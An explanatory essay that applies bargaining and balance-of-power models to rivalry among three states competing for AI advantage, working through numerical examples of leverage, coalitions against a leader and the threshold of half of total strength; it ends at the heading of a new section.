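# Bargaining among three or more AI powers, and coalitions against a leader

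## What does a lead buy when only two powers bargain?

Bargaining theory, a branch of political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. It applies when two states want the same thing and either could fight for it, but both would lose something by fighting. It describes the settlement they should reach instead and explains why they sometimes don't reach it. Researchers now use it to study artificial intelligence because a state that pulls far ahead in AI may gain military and economic power over all the others, and the others want to know how much it could then demand.

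In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is second. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the pursuit of AI with human-level general ability, focuses mostly on those two. The middle powers are states that cannot match either one alone but hold something both want, such as Taiwan's chip factories or the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on. Ranking all these countries on one scale is a simplification. RAND (2026) describes national AI competition as a pentathlon of five separate races, including those to develop the technology, turn it into military power and spread it through the economy, and a country can lead in one and trail in another. For simplicity, we can model the leader as having a strength of 45, the second power 35 and a middle power 20. These figures are illustrative,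 not estimates, and for now the model includes only the first two states.

### War as a costly lottery

Two sides that foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on that outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they don't always do so.

Suppose the leader and the follower dispute a prize worth 1 that they can split, such as territory, a market, or the right to set the rules for some technology. If they fight, the leader takes the whole prize with probability p and the follower takes it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting costs the leader c_L and the follower c_F. On average, then, war is worth p − c_L to the leader and 1 − p − c_F to the follower. These amounts are their reservation values, and each state rejects any offer worth less than its own.

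Suppose a settlement gives the leader a share x and the follower the rest. The leader prefers the settlement to war if x is more than p − c_L. The follower prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_F, or equivalently if x is less than p + c_F. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_L and p + c_F to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is c_L + c_F, the total waste of the war. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, and each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

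The costs in this model are relative to the stakes, so a war that kills many people has a very high c if it is fought over a trivial border strip, but a low c if it is fought for national survival. The model also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks divisibility is easier to achieve than it looks, since states can add money or other issues to a deal, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

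Leverage is the largest share the leader can obtain without a war, which is the upper end of the range, p + c_F. In Fearon's model the leader gets this full share because it moves first. It takes what it wants, and the follower must then either accept the loss or start a war to reverse it. A leader that knows the follower's costs will take the most it can while the follower still prefers giving way to fighting.

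How much a lead is worth depends a good deal on the order of moves. In Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), two states trade offers over an existing division that neither can change without the other's consent or a war. The stronger state therefore has to threaten an attack, and the threat is credible only if war would bring it more than it already has. If so, the other side concedes just enough to prevent war, p − c_L, which is the bottom of the range. The same lead is worth p + c_F to a state that can take a larger share without consent. Leverage in the sense used here is therefore the upper limit on what a lead can bring.

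### From strength to the chance of winning

So far p has come from nowhere. The usual way to derive it from the two sides' strengths is a formula that economists first used for lobbying contests and that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined as a description of combat too. If the leader has strength a and the follower strength d, the leader wins with probability

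p = a^m / (a^m + d^m).

The exponent m sets how decisive the contest is. Two equally strong sides have even odds at any value of m. When m is close to zero, the outcome is nearly a coin toss even if one side is stronger. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its advantage. The results below are for strengths of 45 and 35, with a cost of 0.05 to each side.

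| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's chance of winning (p) | Leader's reservation value | Leader's leverage | Left for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The working value from here on is m = 2. At that value, p is 45² / (45² + 35²), which is 2,025 / 3,250, or 0.62, and the leader can demand up to 0.67 of the prize. Across the rows, the most the leader can demand rises from 0.61 to 0.78, even though the two states' strengths stay the same.

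Nobody knows the true value of m. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, call the formula the workhorse of conflict economics but report that very few researchers have estimated it, or any rival to it, using data from real wars. The main data set covers battles from 1600 to 1989, most of which lasted a day or less, and the historians who scored each side's morale and leadership already knew who had won.

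A rival formula makes the odds depend on the gap between the two strengths instead of their ratio. It can be tuned to give the same 0.62 for strengths of 45 and 35. If both states then double their strength, to 90 and 70, the ratio formula still gives 0.62, but the gap formula, with the same tuning, gives 0.73. The difference matters for AI because both leading states are building capacity quickly. A leader that grows at the same rate as its rival steadily improves its odds under the gap formula but gains nothing under the ratio formula. Jia and Skaperdas cite one study that found the ratio form a good fit for European wars of the seventeenth century, which is thin support for using it on AI. The ratio form is the standard choice mainly because it is easy to work with.

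### What an AI lead changes

In the model, an AI lead raises p, the leader's chance of winning. Suppose new systems lift the leader's strength from 45 to 55 while the rival's stays at 35. Then p rises from 0.62 to 0.71, and the leader's leverage rises from 0.67 to 0.76.

How AI would produce such a rise is largely conjecture. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that a power that alone had AI better than humans at most mental work might be able to develop new kinds of weapons, launch devastating cyber-attacks and run expertly designed influence operations. However, one study of past battles, reviewed by Jia and Skaperdas, found no significant effect of superior technology on an attacker's chance of success, whereas better leadership, intelligence and logistics all raised it. Single battles are a poor guide to a war between AI powers, but if the pattern carries over,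 an AI that plans supply lines and works out the enemy's intentions may raise p more than one that designs a better missile.

The most extreme lead is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest describe as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. In the model, p is close to 1 for such a lead, and the leader can demand nearly everything. Patell and Guest doubt that this advantage is attainable, because the leader would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is a hard technical problem against a nuclear-armed rival.

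Retaliation counts toward c_L, the leader's own cost of war, and its effect depends on the order of moves. Suppose a leader has a 95 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it half the value of the prize. War is worth 0.45 of the prize to it, so it cannot credibly threaten to attack to overturn an even split, even though it would almost certainly win. But c_L does not affect the upper end of the range, so a leader that can take what it wants without attacking, and leave the choice of war to the follower, keeps its full leverage. It therefore matters whether AI supremacy would work mostly through threats or through faits accomplis, and the two-player model leaves that open.

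### Why the two sides may fight anyway

If a range of acceptable deals always exists, war needs a special explanation. Fearon offers two that he finds convincing.

The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his own side's chances at about fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian view, because nobody would have believed a bare claim of strength, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. In the running example, the range closes once the leader's estimate of p exceeds the follower's by more than 0.10, the sum of their costs. If the leader believes its chance is 0.70 and the follower puts it at 0.55, the leader wants at least 0.65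 and the follower will concede at most 0.60.

Agreement about p does not guarantee peace either. Suppose the leader does not know whether war would do 0.05 or 0.15 of damage to the follower. It can demand 0.67, which either kind of follower accepts, or 0.77, which only the more vulnerable kind accepts. The larger demand gives the leader a higher expected payoff if it thinks the follower is more likely than not to be the vulnerable kind. A rational leader may therefore accept an almost one-in-two risk of war.

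AI makes this problem worse in an obvious way. As the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out, satellites can count tanks and measure data centres, but they cannot reveal which algorithms run inside, and companies may keep their best systems in-house for longer and longer. (Well-placed spies would help, oddly enough, to keep the peace.)

The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party will later gain from breaking it and nothing can bind that party. The important case for AI is a shift in power that both sides see coming. In Fearon's model, the two states divide a new prize every period, forever, and the winner of a war gets all future prizes. Suppose the leader's strength will rise from 45 to 55 in the next period and stay there. Suppose also that both sides value each period at nine-tenths of the one before, so the current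 period carries a tenth of the total weight and all later periods together carry nine-tenths. All gains and losses are given as averages per period.

If the follower fights today, it can expect 0.33. If it waits, the leader will use its new strength to push the follower down to 0.24 in every later period. The most the leader can offer to prevent an attack is the whole of today's prize. That gives the follower 0.1 × 1 plus 0.9 × 0.24, or about 0.31, which is less than it expects from fighting, so it attacks. If the leader's strength were going to rise only to 50, the same concession would be worth 0.35, and peace would be possible. Both states would prefer a promise by the leader to keep sharing as before, but the follower knows the leader would have an incentive to break it. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than an attack.

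In the example above, the follower does badly because the leader makes all the offers. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, generalised the result to a much wider set of bargaining procedures. Under these, fighting is unavoidable once the shift in what one side could get by force is larger than the whole surplus that peace would save. Powell admits that this seems to require a very large shift, and that states can usually reduce a shift by moving spending from consumption to arms. Most technologies would not shift power that much. Powerful AI is one of the few that might, which is why preventive war comes up so often in writing about an AI race.

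Promises of good behaviour do not easily solve this. Patell and Guest note that a public pledge works because a state loses something by breaking it, and that losses which restrain an ordinary state may look trivial beside the gains from overwhelming power. Other countries also cannot punish a state they can no longer hurt. But Patell and Guest also note that a real rival would be unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether the United States would abuse it, so modest reassurance may be enough to keep the rival from attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two further doubts about preventive war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme anyway. The second doubt seems stronger, because the first lasts only until governments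 change their minds.

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) takes the textbook view that power decides who gains more from a settlement but does not affect the probability of war. In Powell's 1996 model, by contrast, when each side is unsure of the other's costs, the danger of war depends on the mismatch between the division of power and the existing division of benefits. With an even split of the prize and m = 1, the leader's reservation value is 0.51, barely more than the 0.50 it already holds, so it has little to fight for. At m = 2, its reservation value is 0.57, which gives it a real grievance. On this view, the size of an AI lead matters less than how fast it grows, because treaties, borders and market shares change slowly.

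### Nobody else can join

All of this assumes that there are only two states. The model can represent third parties only through their effect on p, the probability of victory. They cannot offer help in return for something or change sides. Powell called the restriction to two states the "most significant limitation" of the 1996 model, since one old argument about the balance of power depends on how many blocking coalitions could form against a state that seeks dominance. In the running example, the leader is ahead of its rival by 10, and the omitted state has a strength of 20.

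## How much does a third power change what the leader can demand?

The leader has 45 to the second power's 35, a lead of 10. If the middle power lends its 20 to the second power, their combined 55 puts the leader 10 behind. The weakest of the three states therefore decides whether the leader would probably win or lose a war.

Suppose that two allies fight as one state with their combined strength, and that every state that fights loses value equal to 0.05 of the prize. If the middle power joins the rival, the leader wins with probability 45² / (45² + 55²), which is 2,025 / 5,050, or 0.40. If the middle power joins the leader, their side has 65 against 35 and wins with probability 4,225 / 5,450, or 0.78. These figures and the others below for the running example are original calculations, not results from a published study.

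| Middle power's choice | Strengths | Leader's side's chance of winning | Most the leader's side can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the rival | 45 against 55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Stays out | 45 against 35 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Joins the leader | 65 against 35 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The last column adds the opposing side's costs of war to the chance of winning, as in the two-state case. Those costs are 0.10 in the top row, where the opposing side is a coalition of two, and 0.05 in the others. When the middle power joins the rival, the leader's chance of winning falls by 0.22 but its leverage falls by only 0.17, because the two allies together have more to lose from fighting than the rival has alone. The 0.83 in the bottom row is what the leader and the middle power can demand together, and the leader would have to give the middle power part of it in return for its help.

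A coalition constrains a leader even more when the leader cannot take what it wants and has to threaten an attack. Suppose the states currently split the prize evenly. The leader can credibly threaten the rival alone, but war against both the rival and the third power is worth only 0.35 to the leader, less than the half it already has, so that threat is not credible. War is worth almost exactly 0.50 to the coalition, so it has no reason to attack either, and the even split remains.

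### When the third state matters most

The swing is the gap between the leader's side's chance of winning with the middle power's help and the leader's chance with the middle power against it. The table gives the swing for the running example and for a world in which the leader has 70, the second power 20 and the middle power 10. (The swings come from unrounded figures.)

| Decisiveness (m) | 45, 35, 20: middle power against the leader | With the leader | Swing | 70, 20, 10: middle power against the leader | With the leader | Swing |
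|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

At m = 1, the swing equals the middle power's share of total strength. At higher values of m, it depends on whether the middle power is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides which side is stronger. With strengths of 45, 35 and 20, the middle power is pivotal, and the swing rises toward 1 as wars become more decisive. A leader with 70 is stronger than the other two combined, so more decisive wars make its victory more certain whichever side the middle power joins, and the swing shrinks toward zero.

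More decisive wars raise the leader's leverage against the second power alone but lower it against the coalition, from 0.55 at m = 1 to 0.41 at m = 4, because the coalition is stronger than the leader. If AI makes wars more decisive, a leader with less than half of the total strength should worry more about coalitions, even as it becomes more confident of beating any single rival.

The gap between first and second place is therefore a poor measure of a lead. Suppose the second power slips from 35 to 30 while the middle power rises from 20 to 25. The leader's margin over the runner-up grows from 10 to 15, and if the middle power stays out, the leader's leverage rises from 0.67 to 0.74. But if the other two combine, the leader faces 55 both before and after the shift, and can demand only 0.50 in either case.

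### Do allied strengths add up?

These calculations assume that allies' strengths simply add, so that 35 and 20 make 55. An extension of the three-state model in *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) relaxes this assumption. In the basic model, each state's chance of winning is its share of the total strength of those fighting, which is the ratio formula with m = 1. The extension adds a term, α, for the advantage of fighting together. An ally with strength k then wins with probability (k + α) / total, and a lone state with strength k wins with probability (k − 2α) / total.

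A positive α might come from shared technology and strategy, stronger public support for a war fought alongside allies, or the enemy's difficulty in fighting on two fronts. Confused command or allies who hold back would make α negative. Gallop uses only positive values, but negative values matter here too. The strengths in the running example sum to 100, so an α of 2.5 moves 5 points from the leader to the coalition. The table applies the formula to the adjusted strengths, with m = 2.

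| α | Leader against coalition | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 55 against 45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| −2.5 | 50 against 50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 45 against 55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 40 against 60 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 35 against 65 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Small errors in α change the result a lot because the two sides are nearly equal in strength. In the top row, the allies fight barely better than the second power would alone, but both suffer losses from the war. The leader can therefore demand 0.70, more than the 0.67 it could get if the middle power stayed out.

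Even with α at zero, the working value of m = 2 rewards the other two states for combining against the leader, before any bonus for good teamwork. If all three states fought separately, the leader would win with probability 2,025 / (2,025 + 1,225 + 400), or 0.55. If the other two pooled their strength, its chance would drop to 0.40. At m = 1, its chance is 0.45 in both cases. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, proved that two of three contestants will ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns of this sort.

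Allies get that reward only if they fight at the same time. If the leader can fight the second power first and the middle power afterwards, and loses no strength in the first war, its chance of beating both is 0.62 × 0.84, or 0.52, compared with 0.40 if it fights them together. In the war of 1948, the Arab states had a joint plan to attack Israel from several directions. Morey (2018) recounts in *Successful Military Coalitions* that the plan broke down before the fighting began, and that Israel in effect faced them one by one.

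The value of an alliance also depends on what each ally contributes. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, replace the sum of the allies' efforts with a formula in which those efforts can reinforce each other. In their model, alliances are worthwhile when the efforts are moderately complementary, but not when one ally's effort can fully replace the other's, or when neither is much use without the other. Two similar armies can nearly replace each other. A state that builds AI models and a state that makes chips probably complement each other, so adding their efforts may understate what they can do together.

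### Allies who hold back

An ally's strength counts only if the ally uses it. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) builds a model of bargaining and war around this point, and argues that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power because partners free-ride and compete with each other. An early version of the model, in Kenkel and Ramsay's *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (2016), multiplies each state's effort by its military effectiveness, and only the product affects the odds of winning. The 2025 estimates, from data on international disputes, suggest that effectiveness depends mostly on demographic and economic characteristics. A middle power whose 20 comes from a few chip factories may therefore bring less than 20 to a war.

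Free-riding could in theory do more damage than that. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) analyses a contest in which two allies compete with a lone opponent for a prize, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Each ally bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only half of the prize if the pair wins. In equilibrium, the two allies together exert half as much effort as their opponent and win one time in three. If they must then fight each other for the prize, beating the opponent is worth only a quarter of the prize to each of them, so together they exert a quarter of the opponent's effort and win one time in five. Either ally would have had even odds alone against the same opponent, so in this model gaining an ally makes a side less likely to win.

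When Ke and his colleagues ran the contest with students in Munich, the allies held back far less than this. Each ally spent about 16 percent of the prize and the lone player spent about 31 percent, so the two sides were almost even. Allies who expected to fight over the prize afterwards spent about as much as those who would share it peacefully, although nearly half of them later admitted trying to benefit from their partner's effort.

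Victorious allies fought each other as hard as strangers did, so this doesn't show that allies are loyal. Players of every kind spent far more than the theory predicted, perhaps because they enjoyed winning. Governments that have to pay for a real war may behave more as the theory predicts.

Allies who distrust each other may free-ride less than allies who trust each other. In Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, each state divides its resources between production and arms, and the victors take what the losers have not spent on arms. Each ally also allows for some probability that the alliance will collapse into fighting. With resources of 45, 35 and 20, allies who trust each other completely arm so lightly that the leader wins with probability 0.52, although it has only 45 percent of the resources. If the allies see an even chance of collapse, they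 arm more heavily and the leader's chance falls to 0.43. Most of the increase comes from the weakest power, which raises its spending on arms from 38 to 76 percent of its resources, while the second power raises its share only from 45 to 51 percent.

This result depends on the strong assumption that arms a state builds out of fear of its ally still count in full against the common enemy. A state that distrusts its ally might keep those arms at home.

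Holding back also reduces the allies' losses from war. Garfinkel, in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, shows that allies who free-ride waste less on the fight for the prize, even counting what they later spend quarrelling over it. In *A century of coalitions in battle*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) find that coalitions also suffered fewer casualties than forces fighting alone, though perhaps for a different reason. Smaller losses reduce what the leader can demand, because its leverage comes partly from the losses its opponents want to avoid. If each ally's loss from fighting fell from 0.05 to 0.03 and the odds stayed the same, the leader could demand 0.46 instead of 0.50.

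### Who commands

Even allies who are willing to fight have to agree on who gives the orders. In 1914, the British war secretary told the commander of the British force in France to minimise losses and never to come under an allied general's orders. The French commander-in-chief believed he commanded everyone. *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2022) describes how the two armies then haggled over where the British would stand on the Marne, which delayed the offensive and gave the Germans more time to prepare their defences.

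The same article reports the results of 492 major battles between 1900 and 2003. Coalitions won almost 54 percent of their battles, while forces fighting alone won 45 percent. Coalitions won nearly 60 percent when at least two partners had recently fought together, but only 40 percent when none had. These are raw comparisons, and coalitions may win partly because they are larger. But size does not explain the whole benefit of experience, since experience also helped coalitions that were outnumbered. Some of the apparent benefit may not be real, because an earlier battle in the same war could count as experience, and partners who lose their first battle badly may never fight a second.

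Central command seems to help coalitions. Morey examined wars since 1816 and found that coalitions did better the more control their members gave up to a common command. States resist giving up that control because their armies may end up serving foreign aims. Britain and France accepted a single commander only in 1918, when a German offensive threatened to defeat them both. A middle power that feared the second power almost as much as it feared the leader would be even more reluctant to accept a common command.

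In late 2026, losses from poor coordination would probably fall more heavily on a coalition against the United States than on one led by it. Coalitions that included American forces won much more often than they lost, and previous experience together made no difference to their success. China last fought a major war in 1979 and has no partner that has recently fought beside it. Suppose poor coordination gives the rival's coalition an α of −2.5, while the leader's coalition loses nothing. The swing then falls from 0.37 to 0.28, and a leader facing both other powers can demand 0.60 of the prize instead of 0.50.

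## How strong must a leader be before no coalition can check it?

If the stronger side always wins, no coalition can check a leader that has more than half of the total strength. The leader in the running example has 45 out of 100, so it would lose to the other two together, but with 51 it would beat them. Poor coordination among the followers lowers the threshold.

Several well-known models of the balance of power assume that the stronger side always wins, which is the extreme case of the formula for the chance of winning, where m grows without limit. This simplifies the analysis, because all that matters about a coalition is whether it has more than half of the total strength. The difficult case is when each of the three states has less than half, since any two could then destroy the third.

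### Attackers who cannot trust each other

In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) asked whether all the states in such a world could survive. In the model, each state can direct its resources against any other. An attacker that meets no resistance absorbs its victim's resources. Every state sees what the others have done and can switch targets, but switching takes time.

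Suppose the leader and the second power attack the middle power. The middle power cannot stop both, so it uses all 20 of its resources against the second power. The leader, now unopposed, starts to absorb the middle power's resources. Once it has taken more than 5, it will have more than half of the total and can destroy the second power next. The second power therefore has to change sides before that happens, and the middle power survives with whatever it has left. More generally, Wagner argues that a victim's independence depends partly on its attackers' inability to stop each other from taking too much. The quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

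How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the attacker absorbs resources and how fast the others can switch targets. Suppose the second power needs three months to redirect its forces. If the leader absorbs one point a month, the second power can wait until the leader reaches 47. If the leader absorbs two points a month, it gains six in those three months, and the second power is too late even if it responds as soon as the attack begins. AI would weaken this protection if it sped up conquest more than the response.

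Stability in Wagner's sense means only that every state survives, though states may still fight and lose resources. By this standard, systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, but three is the most stable number. If each of three states has less than half the total strength, each is pivotal, and if one disappears, the stronger of the remaining two can overpower the weaker. A fourth state may not be pivotal. Suppose the strengths are 40, 30, 25 and 5. No coalition needs the state with 5 to get past half, and the other three could divide its resources and still keep each other in check, so none of them has much reason to save it.

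Wagner also found that some distributions of power lead to peace as well as survival, and that the most stable of these are unequal. When three states are equally strong, any two are tempted to gain at the third's expense until one of them has close to half the total strength. If the strengths are instead 50, 30 and 20, the leader is evenly matched with the other two combined, so neither side can beat the other. The two weaker states also cannot risk fighting each other, because the leader could then get past half by joining in.

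If the leader and the second power could make a binding agreement, they could split the middle power, with the leader taking 5 and the second power 15. Each would then have 50, and neither could threaten the other. The middle power is protected because neither attacker can trust the other to stop at 50. Wagner therefore concluded that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability, and criticised an earlier theory of coalitions, by the political scientist William Riker, for assuming that states can enforce such agreements. Methods for verifying AI agreements could reduce stability in the same way, because they would make it easier for the two largest powers to keep a deal, including one that harms everyone else.

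### Surviving by paying a rival

Wagner's test leaves out states that survive but lose much of what they had. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) therefore distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has system stability when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, describes a resource-stable system as frozen. If no resources can change hands, no state can lose everything, so resource stability implies system stability, but not the reverse.

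*Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) develops a model in which resource stability requires one state to have exactly half of the resources. The table applies the two tests to three examples.

| Strengths | Can a state be eliminated? | Can one state take resources from another? |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | No | Yes |
| 50, 30, 20 | No | No |
| 55, 30, 15 | Yes | Yes |

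The running example is in the top row, so all three states should survive, though their shares of resources may change. Niou and Powell each pointed out to Wagner that a state facing attack by two others can do better than fight by giving one of them just enough resources to bring that state's share to half of the total. Niou and Ordeshook developed the idea in *A Theory of the Balance of Power* (1986).

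Suppose again that the leader and the second power threaten the middle power. The middle power gives the leader 5, and the strengths become 50, 35 and 15. The middle power has lost a quarter of its strength, but the second power now has to protect what is left, because the leader would have more than half if it took any more. The leader therefore has little reason to attack, since the other two would combine to stop it. If the middle power gave strength to the second power instead, it would have to give 15. The table lists the smallest transfer for each possible target.

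| State under threat from the other two | Cheapest payment | Resulting strengths (leader, second power, middle power) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle power | 5 to the leader | 50, 35, 15 |
| Second power | 5 to the leader | 50, 30, 20 |
| Leader | 15 to the second power | 30, 50, 20 |

A leader just below half gains from any threat that it joins, because it takes the smallest concession to win over. But if the other two threaten it first, it loses a third of its strength and the second power becomes the new leader. The model allows both outcomes from the same starting point, so it does not predict how much leverage a leader with 45 has.

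Wagner accepted that this works if the middle power hands over its 5 immediately, but objected that the other attacker, the second power, may have time to make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete. It can offer to join the middle power against the leader, and both would prefer that to letting the leader gain from the threat.

A state could hand over a trained AI model in hours, but moving a chip factory would take much longer, and its rivals would notice. A state that shares a model also keeps its own copy, whereas in Niou and Ordeshook's model it loses whatever it gives away. If the middle power could raise the leader's strength from 45 to 50 without losing any of its own, the other states could still form a coalition with a strength of 55. The leader would need another 5 to hold half of the total strength, so a state that seeks safety by sharing knowledge may have to give away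 more than if it gave up resources it could not keep.

### Why a winning coalition may not form

In Wagner's model, attackers quarrel during the war. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) considered what happens if attackers expect to quarrel. Their model is about members of a ruling group, such as a military junta, but much of the reasoning also applies to states. As Polborn and Polborn (2025) explain in *Power Consolidation*, any coalition that has more power than everyone outside it can eliminate the outsiders. A new coalition among the survivors can then do the same to the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. So members refuse to join a coalition if they expect to be eliminated next.

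If three states have strengths of 45, 35 and 20, any two could eliminate the third, but all three survive because the weaker partner in each pair would refuse. If the two strongest states eliminated the weakest, the leader would then turn on its partner and win. The weakest state would face the same danger if it helped either of the others.

The leader also benefits from this. Its followers have 55 between them and could destroy it, but the middle power does not want to be left alone with the second power. The followers can still resist an attack, because the model assumes that everyone outside an attacking coalition fights back together. So in this model, a leader with less than half the total can't conquer its followers, but it also won't be destroyed by them.

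Polborn and Polborn give an example with four members, whose strengths are 20, 11, 7 and 3. The total is 41, so a coalition needs at least 21 to win. The strongest member could reach that with any partner, but after eliminating even the weakest member it would be stronger than the others combined, so nobody will join it. The other three have 21 together, enough to eliminate the strongest member. But the member with 11 would then be stronger than the remaining two, who have 10 together, and would eliminate them. Those two therefore refuse to take part, and all four members survive.

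The outcome depends on how strength is divided among the weaker members. Suppose the leader still has just under half of the total and the other three still have 21 between them, but in shares of 8, 7 and 6. They can eliminate the leader as before, but afterwards none of them is stronger than the other two combined, so they would keep each other in check, as the three states in the running example do. All three would gain from attacking and have nothing to fear, so the leader falls.

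A leader slightly below half is therefore safer with one strong follower and several weak ones than with several followers of similar strength. This favours the United States, because China is much stronger in AI than any middle power. Before helping China bring down the United States, a middle power would have to consider what China would do next.

The second power could try to make itself less frightening. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension of the model by Fan (2019), in which members can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. This fails in the running example, because if the second power cut its strength from 35 to 20 to match the middle power, the two would have only 40 between them and the leader's 45 would beat them. It could work with strengths of 40, 35 and 25, because the second power could cut itself to 25 and the two allies would still have 50 against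 the leader's 40. A state would need great confidence in the model to disarm for this reason while facing a stronger rival.

Real politicians do not always look so far ahead. After Lenin died in 1924, Zinoviev and Kamenev allied with Stalin against Trotsky. Stalin soon broke with both and, with new allies, had them expelled from the leadership of the Communist Party. By 1930, he had turned on those allies too. Stalin treated his weaker partners as the model predicts, but the model also predicts that they would have refused to help him.

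### When an AI lead passes half

The leader in the running example can draw level with the other two combined in three ways. It can take 5 from them, which makes the contest 50 against 50. It can destroy 10 of their strength, perhaps by sabotaging their data centres, which makes it 45 against 45. Or it can grow by 10 while they do not grow, which makes it 55 against 55.

An AI lead would probably work mainly through growth, which is the hardest of the three to prevent. Resource stability rules out seizures and forced payments, but it doesn't stop a leader from outgrowing the others within its own borders. The others may then see no attack that would unite them. A leader that expects to pass half through growth also has good reason to avoid provoking anyone until it does.

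How much changes at that point depends on how decisive wars are. The next table shows what the leader can demand from a coalition of the other two as the leader's strength grows and the coalition's stays at 55. As before, the coalition's losses from war are 0.10 of the prize.

| Leader's strength | Share of all strength | Leverage at m = 2 | Leverage if the stronger side always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
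| 45 | 45% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 48% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 55 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 52% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 65 | 54% | 0.68 | 1.00 |

If the stronger side always wins, a leader below half can demand only what its opponents would give up to avoid the damage of war, but a leader just above half can demand everything. At m = 2, there is no such jump, and growing from 50 to 60 raises the leader's leverage by only 0.09. The coalition would still have a 46 percent chance of winning a war against a leader with 60, which is a serious threat when the leader could avoid the war by demanding less.

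The sudden jump in the last column could cause a war. In a later paper, Fearon studied two states bargaining over territory that also affects their chances of winning a war. If those chances change smoothly as territory changes hands, the weaker state makes a series of concessions and there is no war. These concessions can leave it with almost nothing if small gains matter a lot militarily, but the two states usually settle on a stable division if small gains matter less. If a small gain makes the chances jump, war may follow, because the stronger state cannot credibly promise to stop making demands after it gains strength.

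For three states, this suggests that followers might accept many small losses while the leader was well below half, then fight over one that would take it past half. A dispute over a single shipment of advanced chips could become dangerous for that reason, almost regardless of what the chips were worth. The leader might also pass half through growth alone. Whether followers would act before then is a separate problem, because they would have to start a war over something the leader had not yet done.

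### Why half is not a safe guide

Niou and Ordeshook concluded that anarchy produces stability in at least one world, "albeit an abstract one". The working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), compares that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Three of the model's simplifications matter most for an AI leader.

One assumption is that the stronger side is certain to win, but a lead of 51 to 49 is too narrow to stake a country's survival on. With some uncertainty, a leader above half still has to worry about a coalition, and a leader below half may win if it takes the risk. Uncertainty can also make three-member groups unstable. Polborn and Polborn replace certain victory with the running example's formula for the chance of winning, and find that for most values of the exponent, no division of power among three members is stable.

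In these models, power is also a single quantity that states can add up, divide and transfer to one another. But progress across the five races in RAND's account of national AI competition can't be measured in a common unit. A state might have more than half of the world's AI computing power but much less than half of its military strength, and depend on another country for the machines that make its chips. Nobody could say whether such a state had more than half of the world's power, and governments would disagree about it. This is dangerous because a leader that thought it had more than half might make demands that the states behind it, thinking it had less, were willing to fight over.

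The most serious omission is nuclear weapons. In Wagner's model, a state with more than half of all resources can eliminate the others because they cannot hurt it enough to matter. A follower whose nuclear arsenal can survive an attack could still do more damage to the leader than conquest is worth.

AI might help a leader find and destroy such an arsenal, but that would not necessarily make conventional war more attractive. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. A follower that feared losing its arsenal might use it early, so the leader would have to treat even a limited war as one that could turn nuclear. This would give some protection to China, which has nuclear weapons. Most middle powers have none, so once a leader had passed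 half, their safety would depend on whether a nuclear-armed ally was willing to risk nuclear war for them.

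## Will a third power join the leader, join the rival or stay out?

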